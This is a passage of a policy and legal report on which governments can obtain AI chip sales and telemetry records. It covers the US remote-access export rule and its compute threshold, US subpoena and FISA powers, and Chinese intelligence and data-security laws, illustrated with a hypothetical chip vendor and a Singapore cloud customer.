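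So Commerce obtained, or at least sought, NVIDIA's sales records about 18 months before the subpoenas became public. Public estimates of the sums involved differ, which also shows why investigators want NVIDIA's own files. A letter from senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) puts Megaspeed's purchases of advanced NVIDIA chips since June 2024 at more than $4.8 billion, whereas AsiaOne reports $13.3 billion in contracts for export-controlled NVIDIA hardware. The two figures may measure different things, and NVIDIA's order and delivery records could probably reconcile them.

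### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, export controls restricted selling chips to Chinese companies much more than renting them chips in other countries. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. A company in Beijing could therefore rent GPUs in Singapore that it could not buy.

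BIS narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It is an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the agency considers public comments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's announcement (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment.

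The rule adds § 744.24 to the export regulations. An exporter now needs a license if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to ask, so a vendor can't protect itself by not checking a suspicious customer's tenants.

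The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. Suppose a Singapore data center bought its GPUs to serve local banks and later rents most of them to a Chinese group. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this change of use can require a license even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

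A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenants are. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter, reexporter or transferor meets certain reporting requirements. A US cloud company can therefore equip a Singapore data center without the license a Singapore-owned neocloud would need, but the chipmaker or another party to the transaction has to report to the government.

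### How many chips is 12,000,000?

Section 744.24 defines a significant amount of computing power as more than 12,000,000 in aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). BIS has used this measure in its chip controls since 2023. For one chip,

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS equals the peak rate on a typical data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers. If a chip supports several sizes, the calculation uses the one that gives the highest result. It leaves out the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" data with many zeros.

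The server-module version of NVIDIA's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758.

A tenant would therefore exceed the threshold with 758 H100s, or about 95 of the usual eight-GPU servers. It would take 992 of the slower H100s on standard expansion cards, which have a TPP of about 12,100 each, but only 334 of the newer B200s, which have about 36,000 each. Since each generation of chip is faster, a fixed threshold will cover smaller and smaller clusters.

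### Why a data center has to track ownership and use

To tell whether it is below the threshold, a neocloud has to know which tenants have a parent in a listed country and how much computing power each of them can use, not just how many GPUs it has in total.

The neocloud's ownership file needs more than the tenant's registration papers, because a company registered in Singapore counts as Chinese for the license test if its ultimate parent is in Beijing. BIS also requires data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence", including checking whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. This check is broader than the license test, so the neocloud has to look for minority Chinese investors even though they would not normally make the tenant's ultimate parent Chinese.

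The usage file has to cover several sites. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads and operate as one. If a Chinese-owned tenant rents 500 H100s in Singapore and 300 in a linked facility in Malaysia, its total at 15,832 per chip is about 12.7 million. That total exceeds the threshold, although neither site does on its own.

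TPP measures capacity, not work done. On a plain reading, a tenant with 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one with 700 for a year does not. Monthly invoices that list only total chip-hours might not show the weekend peak, so the operator needs dated records of how many chips each tenant could use at once.

It is also unclear whether the operator should count each tenant's capacity separately or add them together. The rule's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country, while Morrison Foerster describes the test as covering "companies". If the threshold applies to each tenant, a neocloud could rent 500 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a license. If it applies to all tenants combined, renting that many to just two of them would exceed it. A cautious operator would track both totals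 until BIS clarifies the rule.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online store. To rely on this exemption, a data center needs evidence of both what the tenant runs and how many chips it rents. The least intrusive evidence is a written statement from the tenant, which telemetry might support. But an operator that examined the tenant's programs would be looking at content, which is outside the definition of compute records and has stronger legal protection.

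Lawyers may challenge parts of the rule. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". One objection is that a tenant receives the results of computation but never the chip, which is why BIS treated cloud services as outside its rules in 2009. BIS can answer that it is regulating the chip, because export law already counts a change in a product's end use as a transfer within a country. That answer is stronger for a data center that changed its business after the rule took effect than for one that signed its contracts when BIS's published position allowed them.

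A neocloud that doubts BIS's authority still has a practical reason to comply, because it needs more chips. BIS also threatens import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status under US export controls for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats give Singapore's government its own reason to ask the neocloud for tenant records.

### What the Chip Security Act would add

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify the location of advanced chips after selling them. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and by mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might include in its annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Under the draft, exporters could use facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips.

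These options create different records. An inspection produces a dated report on one site, and an attestation produces a signed statement that could be false. Location signals would produce a continuing history for each chip, using the kind of delay measurement that NVIDIA has developed. The 2025 text would also have required exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved or changed hands without permission. It would have let the Commerce Department keep its own record of each chip's location and current user. BIS would then hold this data and would not need to ask the vendor for it.

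The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account. On 30 November, NVIDIA decided to require Fleet Intelligence for non-US neoclouds. This makes the association's claim harder to defend, although the tool's published field list does not include a verified location.

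### Subpoenas for business records abroad

Prosecutors who want a chipmaker's sales files can use a grand jury subpoena, which they can prepare without a judge's approval, whether or not the company is a "provider" under the CLOUD Act. If the company objects that the records are irrelevant, a court will enforce the subpoena unless it finds no reasonable possibility that they will help the investigation. A company that receives a subpoena as a witness can generally tell its customer about it, unless a court order or statute forbids it.

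US courts can fine a company that refuses to hand over records because they are abroad, as the Bank of Nova Scotia cases show. The bank argued that Bahamian secrecy law forbade it to hand over its Bahamas branch's customer records, and a court fined it $500 a day for contempt. An appeals court upheld the order in 1982. When prosecutors then sought records from several Caribbean branches, including those in the Cayman Islands, the fine rose to $25,000 a day and totaled $1,825,000. The appeals court upheld that fine too, in 1984.

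Both decisions involved a single company with foreign branches, and a court would have more to consider if a separate foreign company held the records. The decisions are therefore a good guide to what would happen if a US chipmaker refused to retrieve its own contracts from Dublin, but much less useful for the tenant files of an independent neocloud, which the chipmaker has no right to take.

### The 2021 request for chip supply data

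The Commerce Department has also obtained chip companies' records by asking the whole industry for them. In September 2021, during the global chip shortage, it published a questionnaire for companies that made or bought semiconductors, with answers due by 8 November. It asked manufacturers for their inventories, order backlogs, production times and main customers. The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she would have to consider compulsory measures if companies did not respond.

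South Korea's government raised the request with US officials, objecting that it was too broad and put trade secrets at risk. Samsung and SK Hynix, the country's two large memory-chip makers, sold to competing electronics companies and had promised many of them confidentiality. Taiwan's government promised to support its companies if the United States made unreasonable demands. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes chips for many of the world's leading designers, said it would not reveal sensitive customer information.

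All three companies answered by the deadline but withheld details about individual customers. Commerce received more than 150 responses and did not publicly carry out its threat. In January 2022 it published aggregate findings, including that chip buyers' median inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days in 2021.

The companies could negotiate because Commerce needed general information about a shortage and did not need most customers' names. Smuggling investigators, however, usually want the customer's identity. The 2021 episode is therefore weak evidence that a chipmaker could withhold names from BIS today, particularly if it needs a license for its next shipment.

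### Foreign intelligence collection under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the US government compel service providers to help it collect the communications of non-Americans abroad. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorize the collection for up to a year at a time. A special court reviews the categories of intelligence and the procedures, but it does not approve each target. The government then sends the provider a secret directive, which the provider can challenge before that court but can't disclose to the customer.

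Congress widened the definition of a provider in April 2024, after the FISA courts ruled that it did not cover a company that press reports identified as a data center operator. The definition now includes any service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to send or store communications. Congress made exceptions for homes, hotels, restaurants and some community facilities. Critics argued that the new wording could cover almost any business that maintains a router or a server. The Justice Department promised to apply it only to the type of company in the court case, but that promise does not change the statute.

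A neocloud under US jurisdiction would probably have met the old definition as a remote computing service. The change matters more for landlords and contractors that maintain the machines and have no relationship with the tenants. A chipmaker with remote access to customers' servers might also fit the new wording, although one that only receives readings could more easily argue that it doesn't.

Section 702 authorizes the collection of a foreign target's communications, so it is poorly suited to obtaining a sales ledger. It could plausibly cover telemetry in transit from a Singapore server to the vendor, since the telemetry is sent over a network and the target can be a company. The government would still need a foreign intelligence purpose that fits an approved category, and there appears to be no public example of such a use. The statute also lacks a provision like the CLOUD Act's on data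 stored abroad, so its reach over foreign servers is less clear.

The 2024 law kept Section 702 in force until 20 April 2026, and the power to start new collection after that date depends on later legislation. If Section 702 lapses, FISA's transitional rules let existing directives continue until the yearly authorization behind them expires, so a vendor may still have to comply after the lapse.

Another part of FISA once let investigators obtain almost any business record with a court order, but Congress let that broad power expire in March 2020. The older version that remains covers only a few kinds of business, including common carriers, so investigators may be able to use it to obtain a freight company's shipping file but not the chipmaker's record of the same transaction.

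### Congressional demands on NVIDIA

Congress began its own inquiries in November 2026, after press reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, through a Megaspeed executive. Huang told lawmakers he did not believe he had shared sensitive information with her. In a letter of 11 November, senators asked the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records on NVIDIA chip exports. A week later, the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked NVIDIA and Commerce for briefings, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*.

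When NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, the chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that the company preserve all related documents and correspondence, "no matter how tangential you may deem them to be" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

A company doesn't have to hand anything over in response to a congressional briefing request or a demand to preserve records, because neither is a subpoena. A preservation demand still matters for data that software deletes on a schedule. If telemetry about Megaspeed's machines is relevant and would be deleted after a year, NVIDIA would be taking a serious legal risk by allowing the deletion, because destroying records to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a crime.

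Congressional committees can issue subpoenas if requests fail. These committees are a particular concern for confidentiality because they can publish what they receive. A customer list that BIS would keep in an investigative file could become an exhibit at a public hearing, where any foreign government could read it.

### Compulsion and the price of a license

Companies make many of these disclosures without being ordered to. A company applying for an export license gives BIS information because it wants to ship its product. For example, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January sets conditions for licenses to sell certain advanced chips to China. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau can be no more than half of what the company ships to customers for use in the United States, so an exporter has to reveal its US sales volume to show that it meets this condition. The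 buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

An exporter can legally refuse these terms and give up the sale. A chipmaker with other markets can realistically do this, but refusing is much harder for a neocloud in Singapore whose whole business is renting out American chips. Such a company may hand over its records faster under a license condition than a US bank would under a subpoena.

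The difference between an order and a condition also matters for the customer. Confidentiality clauses commonly allow a company to disclose what the law requires, but they may not excuse a disclosure it makes to get a license. A company can ask a court to cancel or narrow a subpoena, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most licensing decisions from the ordinary form of judicial review. Corporate transparency reports count legal demands and normally leave out what a company files with a license application, so the low numbers that Microsoft and AWS publish don't measure these disclosures.

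NVIDIA's requirement that neoclouds install Fleet Intelligence is one step further removed from a government order, because NVIDIA imposes it by contract. The neocloud is accountable to NVIDIA, which wants to stay in good standing with BIS.

### The result for the example vendor and its Singapore customer

BIS does not need a judge's approval or a criminal case to ask the example vendor for its sales and shipping files on the Singapore neocloud. Keeping the contracts in Dublin makes little difference, because the California parent controls them and the chips are subject to US export rules. If the dashboard is a remote computing service, BIS may need the neocloud's consent or help from prosecutors to get the telemetry. The vendor can make that consent a condition of sale.

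The neocloud now has a reason to reveal the tenant that prosecutors could not identify through the CLOUD Act. Suppose the tenant with a parent in Beijing has been renting 800 H100s since the summer. By 17 February 2027, the neocloud must either obtain a license, which means telling BIS about the tenant, or reduce the rental to 757 chips or fewer. If it does neither, it risks losing future shipments. If the neocloud rents the tenant only 300 chips and has no similar tenants, § 744.24 does not require a license. But the neocloud still needs a license for any new advanced chips it brings into Singapore, and BIS can ask about tenants during that application.

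The vendor will also want the tenant's ownership file, since failing to ask for it could later count as "knowledge". Until now, the vendor has held only the serial numbers and activity of the neocloud's machines. If it adds the tenant's name and parent company to the same database, support engineers in Shanghai will be able to open them too. The Chinese government could then obtain information that the vendor collected to satisfy the US government.

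## What can China require under Article 7 of its National Intelligence Law?

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to help the state's intelligence agencies. Western officials often cite it when they warn about companies with staff in China. The example vendor has support engineers in Shanghai who can open the whole telemetry database. But Chinese officials who wanted those records would probably rely on other laws, which set out a clearer duty to hand over data.

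### The duty to help and the power to ask

China's legislature passed the law in June 2017 and amended it in 2018. Under Article 7, every organization and citizen must "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", in the translation used by the US telecommunications regulator. They must also keep secret what they learn about intelligence work. The article states these duties in general terms and sets no procedure or deadline, so a company has nothing definite to do until an agency asks for something.

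The power to ask comes from Article 14, under which the intelligence arms of the state security ministry, the police and the military may ask organizations and citizens for "necessary" help (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国国家情报法*, 2018). The verb in the Chinese text, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "require". Article 16 is closer to a power to demand records. Officers who have approval and show identification may question organizations and individuals and read or take relevant files. The article does not require a judge's approval.

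Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of people and organizations. Other articles forbid officers from exceeding their powers or leaking trade secrets, and let anyone report abuses. None of these articles gives a company a way to contest a request before complying.

The law has no penalty for simply declining to help. Article 28 punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work with a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and with criminal charges in serious cases. Article 29 sets the same penalties for leaking secrets about the work. Murray Scot Tanner, an American defense analyst, noted in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to assist. A company that deleted a file after officers asked for it would clearly be obstructing them. If it only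 declined in writing, the officers could decide whether to treat that as obstruction.

### Does Article 7 bind every Chinese company in the world?

*How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, interprets the law most broadly, saying it made cooperation a requirement "for all Chinese everywhere". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made a more careful legal case in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), when it barred US telecommunications companies from spending federal subsidies on equipment from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer. The FCC noted that the law does not define "organization" and, unlike comparable Chinese security laws, has no territorial limit. It concluded that the law could cover a Chinese parent company's foreign subsidiaries.

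The FCC took much of this reading from Mannheimer Swartling, a Swedish law firm that worked from an English translation and did not claim to interpret the law as a Chinese lawyer would. The FCC also relied on the agencies' power to operate abroad, but that power concerns where officers may work, not which foreign companies must help them. Because the FCC was assessing a security risk, it only had to show that China might be able to compel Huawei's American subsidiary to help.

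In May 2018, Huawei filed with the FCC a 37-page opinion it had commissioned from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, compared the opinion's claims with the views of outside lawyers. Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law lets officials demand a backdoor (a hidden way into equipment), that the law protects companies' legitimate interests, and that Huawei's foreign subsidiaries and staff are outside the law's territorial jurisdiction. The London firm Clifford Chance called the analysis sound but noted that it was not authorized to advise on Chinese law. Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, said that China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad.

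Jeremy Daum, an American scholar who founded the site China Law Translate, reached a similar view in 2024. He doubts that Article 7 was meant to make anyone actively gather intelligence. He emphasizes the words "in accordance with law", which may bring in limits from other statutes, such as China's Personal Information Protection Law. He also points to Article 11, which describes the intelligence that agencies should collect as information about conduct that has a foreign connection and endangers China's security or interests.

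These arguments weaken the claim of an unlimited duty, but they give a company little protection against a demand for compute records. Article 14 is itself law, so a request that follows it is arguably "in accordance with law". Privacy law might protect the name of a customer's director, but no Chinese statute appears to protect a chipmaker's telemetry from China's own security agencies. Article 11 is also less restrictive than it looks, because if US officials were using a vendor's records to track Chinese tenants, Chinese officials could easily describe that as foreign conduct that harms China's interests. Under Article 2, intelligence work should also inform major national decisions and protect economic development.

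The Huawei dispute was mostly about backdoors, and handing over an existing file is much simpler than building a secret way into a product. Zhong Lun's best argument, that no law authorizes a demand for a backdoor, therefore does not apply to a demand for existing records. Lawyers told Yang that Huawei would find it especially hard to refuse to provide data stored in China. One of them, Wang Congwei of the Beijing Jingshi law firm, said Huawei "cannot refuse".

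### Could a company refuse and go to court?

Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, thinks Article 7's wording matters much less than the absence of courts that can stop the state. Chinese courts "are an arm of the state", he told Reynolds in *US Legal Expert*. *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2023) similarly concludes that the Communist Party relies on legal rules when they favor it and otherwise departs from them.

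Huawei commissioned a rebuttal, which argued that companies can sue Chinese agencies under the Administrative Procedure Law and cited a public directory with millions of court cases. In a post reproduced in *Huawei* (2019), Clarke acknowledged that Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania had largely supported the company's position.

The directory shows that people in China do sue officials, but Huawei needed an example of a company that had successfully refused a security agency. An unnamed partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that technology companies have no way to do this, and Yang found no public example of a company refusing other than by leaving the country. A 2018 interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court also bars administrative suits in some of the most relevant cases, those over acts that the police or state security carry out under express authority in the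 Criminal Procedure Law.

Clarke's argument is also a reason to doubt that Article 7 created the risk. In 2005, 12 years before the National Intelligence Law, a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo gave the authorities information about his emails. If the state can get what it wants without Article 7, repealing the article would do little to protect a company's records. Daum partly agrees. He accepts that companies would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security agencies, however one reads the article.

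### Three laws with clearer duties

Chinese officials can choose among several laws when they want a company's data. The table lists the provisions that best fit a demand for compute records.

| Law | What officials can demand | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law, Articles 14 and 16 | Necessary help, and access to files | None named for a plain refusal; up to 15 days' detention for obstruction |
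| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Data needed for national security or a criminal investigation | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for the company, 10,000 to 100,000 for responsible staff |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Technical support from network operators | Probably the same amounts, if the operator ignores an order to comply or the case is serious |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 26 | Documents and data relevant to a counterespionage task | The fines in the Data Security Law |

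The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, comes closest to an American subpoena for business records. Police and state security organs must go through "strict" approval procedures within the government, and organizations and individuals must then cooperate. The largest fine for a company that refuses to cooperate is about $74,000 (at 6.8 yuan to the dollar), which would not deter a major chipmaker. A fine of up to $15,000 on a manager and the prospect of further questioning might be more persuasive.

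Under the Cybersecurity Law, network operators must give "technical support and assistance" to police and state security organs that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the version in force since 1 January 2026, defines operators as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services. A company with its own office network probably qualifies as an operator. Technical support could include exporting a table or explaining what its fields mean. The law also requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, so officials have more records to request.

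An operator can probably still be fined for refusing this support, though the English texts are unclear. The 2016 version of the law included such a fine, but CSET's translation of the amended law does not. However, the amending decision, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), moved only the first item of the old penalty article into a new one and did not repeal the item on refusing support. Its numbering of the later articles also works only if the rest of the old article remains.

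The Counter-Espionage Law is narrower because officers must be working on a counterespionage task, but China widened the law's definition of espionage in 2023. According to Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide for foreign companies, the definition now covers illegally providing foreigners with "documents, data, materials, or items" that concern national security, as well as state secrets and intelligence. Officers could therefore investigate a vendor that collects data about Chinese tenants and passes it to BIS and, with approval from the head of a city-level state security organ, take the vendor's data.

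China has at least once dropped a proposal to add to these powers. The final version of a major data regulation left out draft provisions on government access to technology companies' data, according to *China's new data security regulation dropped provisions allowing government to access data* (Geopolitechs, 2024). The omission did not affect the existing duty in the Data Security Law.

### Whom the laws reach

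Suppose a Chinese cloud company has a subsidiary in Singapore. The parent in China must comply with all four laws. Zhong Lun and the FCC disagree on whether the National Intelligence Law also binds the subsidiary directly. Clarke thinks this makes little practical difference, because Chinese officials can tell the parent to order the disclosure, and a wholly owned subsidiary has to obey its owner. Singapore's law might forbid the disclosure, but the subsidiary would have to defy its parent to follow it.

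A foreign vendor's subsidiary registered in Shanghai is an organization under Chinese law even if Americans own all of it. *Safeguarding Our Future*, a 2023 bulletin from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, warns that Chinese laws give the government expanded grounds for accessing data held by US companies in China. The government can plainly reach the subsidiary's own customer files. In practice, it can also reach records stored in California if the subsidiary's staff can open them. The Data Security Law covers the use of data in China as well as its storage, and an engineer who reads a table on a screen in Shanghai is using the data there.

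Clarke's argument about ownership does not extend from a Chinese subsidiary to its foreign parent, since a subsidiary cannot order its parent to do anything. In the U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *Interview with Donald Clarke*, he says that operating in China exposes a company to government pressure but does not give China legal jurisdiction over it. He asks whether China could forbid General Motors to sell a subsidiary in Mexico merely because the company also operates in China. The Cybersecurity Law does allow penalties, including frozen assets, for foreigners who endanger China's cybersecurity from abroad, but that provision does not oblige a California company to produce its records.

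Which employees the National Intelligence Law covers depends on the article. Articles 7 and 14 apply to "citizens", so they do not cover an American engineer who works in Shanghai. Article 16 lets officers question "individuals", which would include the American, and the Data Security Law also covers individuals. ODNI is mainly concerned about locally employed Chinese nationals, whom the state might compel to help its intelligence services. Officers can approach these employees without going through the employer.

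Read literally, Article 7 also covers a Chinese citizen who works in California. But a legal duty does not show that anyone has asked a particular person for anything, so The Cipher Brief goes too far in concluding that foreign governments should treat all Chinese citizens as potential intelligence collectors. Knowing where employees are and which records they can open is more useful to a vendor than knowing their citizenship. Chinese police can detain an engineer in Shanghai but not one in California, although they may be able to pressure the California engineer's relatives in China.

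Moving the logins to Hong Kong would change which laws apply. CSET's translator notes that "within the PRC" in the Cybersecurity Law does not include Hong Kong, which has its own national security laws. But the move might not reduce the risk much. Clarke says Latham & Watkins, an American law firm, cut its Hong Kong office off from its US servers, and he assumes it feared that the authorities could walk in and demand access.

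### The H20 summons

The best-known Chinese demand on an AI chipmaker was about a chip's design rather than the company's customers. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the risk of backdoors in the chip and submit supporting documents. It mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and cited China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, but not the National Intelligence Law.

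NVIDIA denied the allegation, saying in a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company distinguished a permanent flaw in the hardware from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone-finding feature. That distinction is harder to maintain now that NVIDIA is making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for non-US neoclouds.

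The summons shows that China can use ordinary regulatory law to openly demand information from a foreign chipmaker that wants to sell there. It is weaker evidence that China can get compute records this way. NVIDIA did not publish a list of the documents it submitted, and nothing public suggests that the regulator asked who was renting NVIDIA chips outside China. The Cybersecurity Law says that regulators may use information they obtain in cybersecurity work only for cybersecurity. The penalty for breaking this rule is disciplinary action against the responsible officials, which gives a company little assurance that its documents will stay with the regulator.

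### Ireland's decision on TikTok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has examined remote access from China in much more detail. In May 2025, it announced a €530 million fine against TikTok, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Of this, €485 million was for unlawfully transferring European users' data to China, and the rest was for failing to inform users properly. The data was mostly on servers outside China, but staff in China could open it remotely, and EU law treats such access as a transfer.

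TikTok's own assessment identified Chinese laws that differed materially from EU standards, including the counterespionage, cybersecurity and national intelligence laws. The Commission found that TikTok had failed to verify, guarantee and demonstrate that data accessed from China had essentially the same protection as in the EU. TikTok told the inquiry that it did not store European users' data in China, then disclosed in April 2025 that it had found a limited amount there.

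The Commission did not find that the Chinese government had obtained any of the data, and TikTok said it had never received a request from Chinese authorities for European users' data. The company lost because EU law required it to show that the data was protected, so the decision is evidence of a legal risk.

The Commission gave TikTok six months to comply and ordered it to suspend the transfers if it did not. TikTok appealed, and the Irish High Court put the suspension on hold while the case continued. That ruling did not settle whether TikTok's safeguards were adequate.

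For a chip vendor, the decision applies directly only to personal data, such as the names of a tenant's directors or account holders. EU privacy law does not normally cover GPU temperatures or power readings. But the Commission's view of remote access also makes sense for telemetry, because the Shanghai engineers can open the vendor's database wherever it is stored.

### Why there are no published orders

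There appears to be no published Chinese order that requires a chipmaker or cloud provider to hand over compute records, but this tells us very little about how often China makes such demands. Article 7 requires people to keep intelligence work secret, and Article 29 lets the authorities detain those who leak it, so even weekly requests would probably leave no public record. For the same reason, a company's statement that it has received no request is weak evidence, even when it is true.

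Some enforcement becomes public when the authorities want it to. Zhong Lun's guide describes how the Suzhou state security bureau took action in late 2022 against Capvision, a consulting firm that had gathered information on sensitive industries for clients, some of them close to governments and intelligence agencies. The case shows that China uses its security laws against companies that deal in business information, but not how often officials quietly ask a company for a file. Better evidence of that would have to come from outside the official record, such as from former employees or a vendor's access logs.

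### The result for the example vendor's Shanghai staff

Suppose Chinese state security officers want to know how much the US government can see of the Beijing-owned tenant in Singapore. Without settling what Article 7 means, they can send the vendor's Shanghai subsidiary a demand under the Data Security Law, or approach one of its support engineers. The engineer can open the telemetry for the Singapore neocloud's machines, along with the tenant's name and parent company if the vendor has added them.

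The subsidiary could object that the records belong to its parent and are outside China, but it would be objecting to the agency that wants the data, and a court would be unlikely to help. The engineer is in a worse position, because refusing could lead to a fine or detention, and warning colleagues in California could count as leaking a secret. The vendor might learn of the demand only if someone noticed an unusual query in the database logs.

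If the vendor cancels its Shanghai subsidiary's logins, Chinese intelligence officers can still take the subsidiary's own sales and support files and tell its managers to ask the California parent for the rest. The parent can refuse, since Chinese law gives the subsidiary no power over it. China would then have to pressure the parent through its sales in China or the safety of its staff there, and the parent would at least know that someone had asked for the records.

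## What do data localization rules change?

Data localization rules usually make it easier for the state that imposes them to get compute records, but they often don't reduce other states' access. Some rules require a company to keep a copy of the data in the country. Stricter ones bar it from storing the data elsewhere or require it to get approval before sending the data abroad.

### How each rule affects access

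| Rule | State that imposes it | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy in the country | Gains access if someone there can open the copy | Lose nothing |
| Store the data only in the country | Gains the same access | Lose access only if nobody under their power can still log in |
| Get approval before export | Can stop the data from leaving | Can still issue orders, but a company that obeys may break local law |

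The United States and China can already reach the example vendor's whole telemetry database, and Singapore can reach one customer's share. If Ireland required the vendor to keep a copy in Dublin that local staff could open, Ireland would gain access to everything in the copy, and no other state would lose access.

If Ireland also made the vendor delete its copy in California, the United States would still have access as long as engineers in California could log in to the Dublin server. Canceling those logins would end that direct access, but the parent company would still control its subsidiary's records, so a cautious analyst would still count the United States among the governments with access.

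Where a rule requires approval for data transfers, a regulator may treat viewing the data from abroad as a transfer, as Ireland's regulator did with TikTok staff in China. Each approved transfer can increase the number of governments able to obtain the data, because people in another country can then hand it over.

### China's storage and export rules

China requires certain companies to store certain data locally and get approval before sending it abroad. Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law, as machine-translated on the US government's ClinRegs site, applies to operators of critical information infrastructure. They must store in China the personal information and "important data" that they collect or generate there. If they have a genuine business need to send it abroad, they must first pass a security assessment.

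Critical information infrastructure includes networks in communications, energy, transport, water, finance and e-government whose failure could seriously endanger national security or the public interest. Regulators decide which operators qualify, then notify them. A chipmaker's sales office in Shanghai probably wouldn't qualify, but a state telecommunications company with a large GPU cluster might.

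Other companies have more freedom over where they store data, but they also need an assessment to export important data. According to a summary on Mondaq, they also need one if, since the start of the year, they have exported non-sensitive personal information on more than 1 million people or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. A chip vendor's list of business contacts is unlikely to include close to a million people. An approval lasts three years and can be extended.

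China may also require large online platforms to keep personal information in a domestic data center with a Chinese national in charge, under a draft rule described in another newsletter on Mondaq. This would ensure that China could coerce someone with authority over the data.

### Could telemetry or customer lists be "important data"?

Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) defines important data as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if compromised. Whether data qualifies also depends on its field, region, precision and scale. Each industry's regulator draws up its own catalogue of important data, so a vendor can't classify its telemetry from the general definition alone.

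The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (March 2024) gave exporters some certainty. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a company should not need an important-data assessment unless regulators have notified it that its data is important or have publicly classified the data that way. Free-trade zones can also publish "negative lists" of data that needs an export procedure, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Era of Regulation for Cross-Border Transfers in China*. If the vendor's Shanghai subsidiary were in such a zone, it could export anything not on the list without an assessment.

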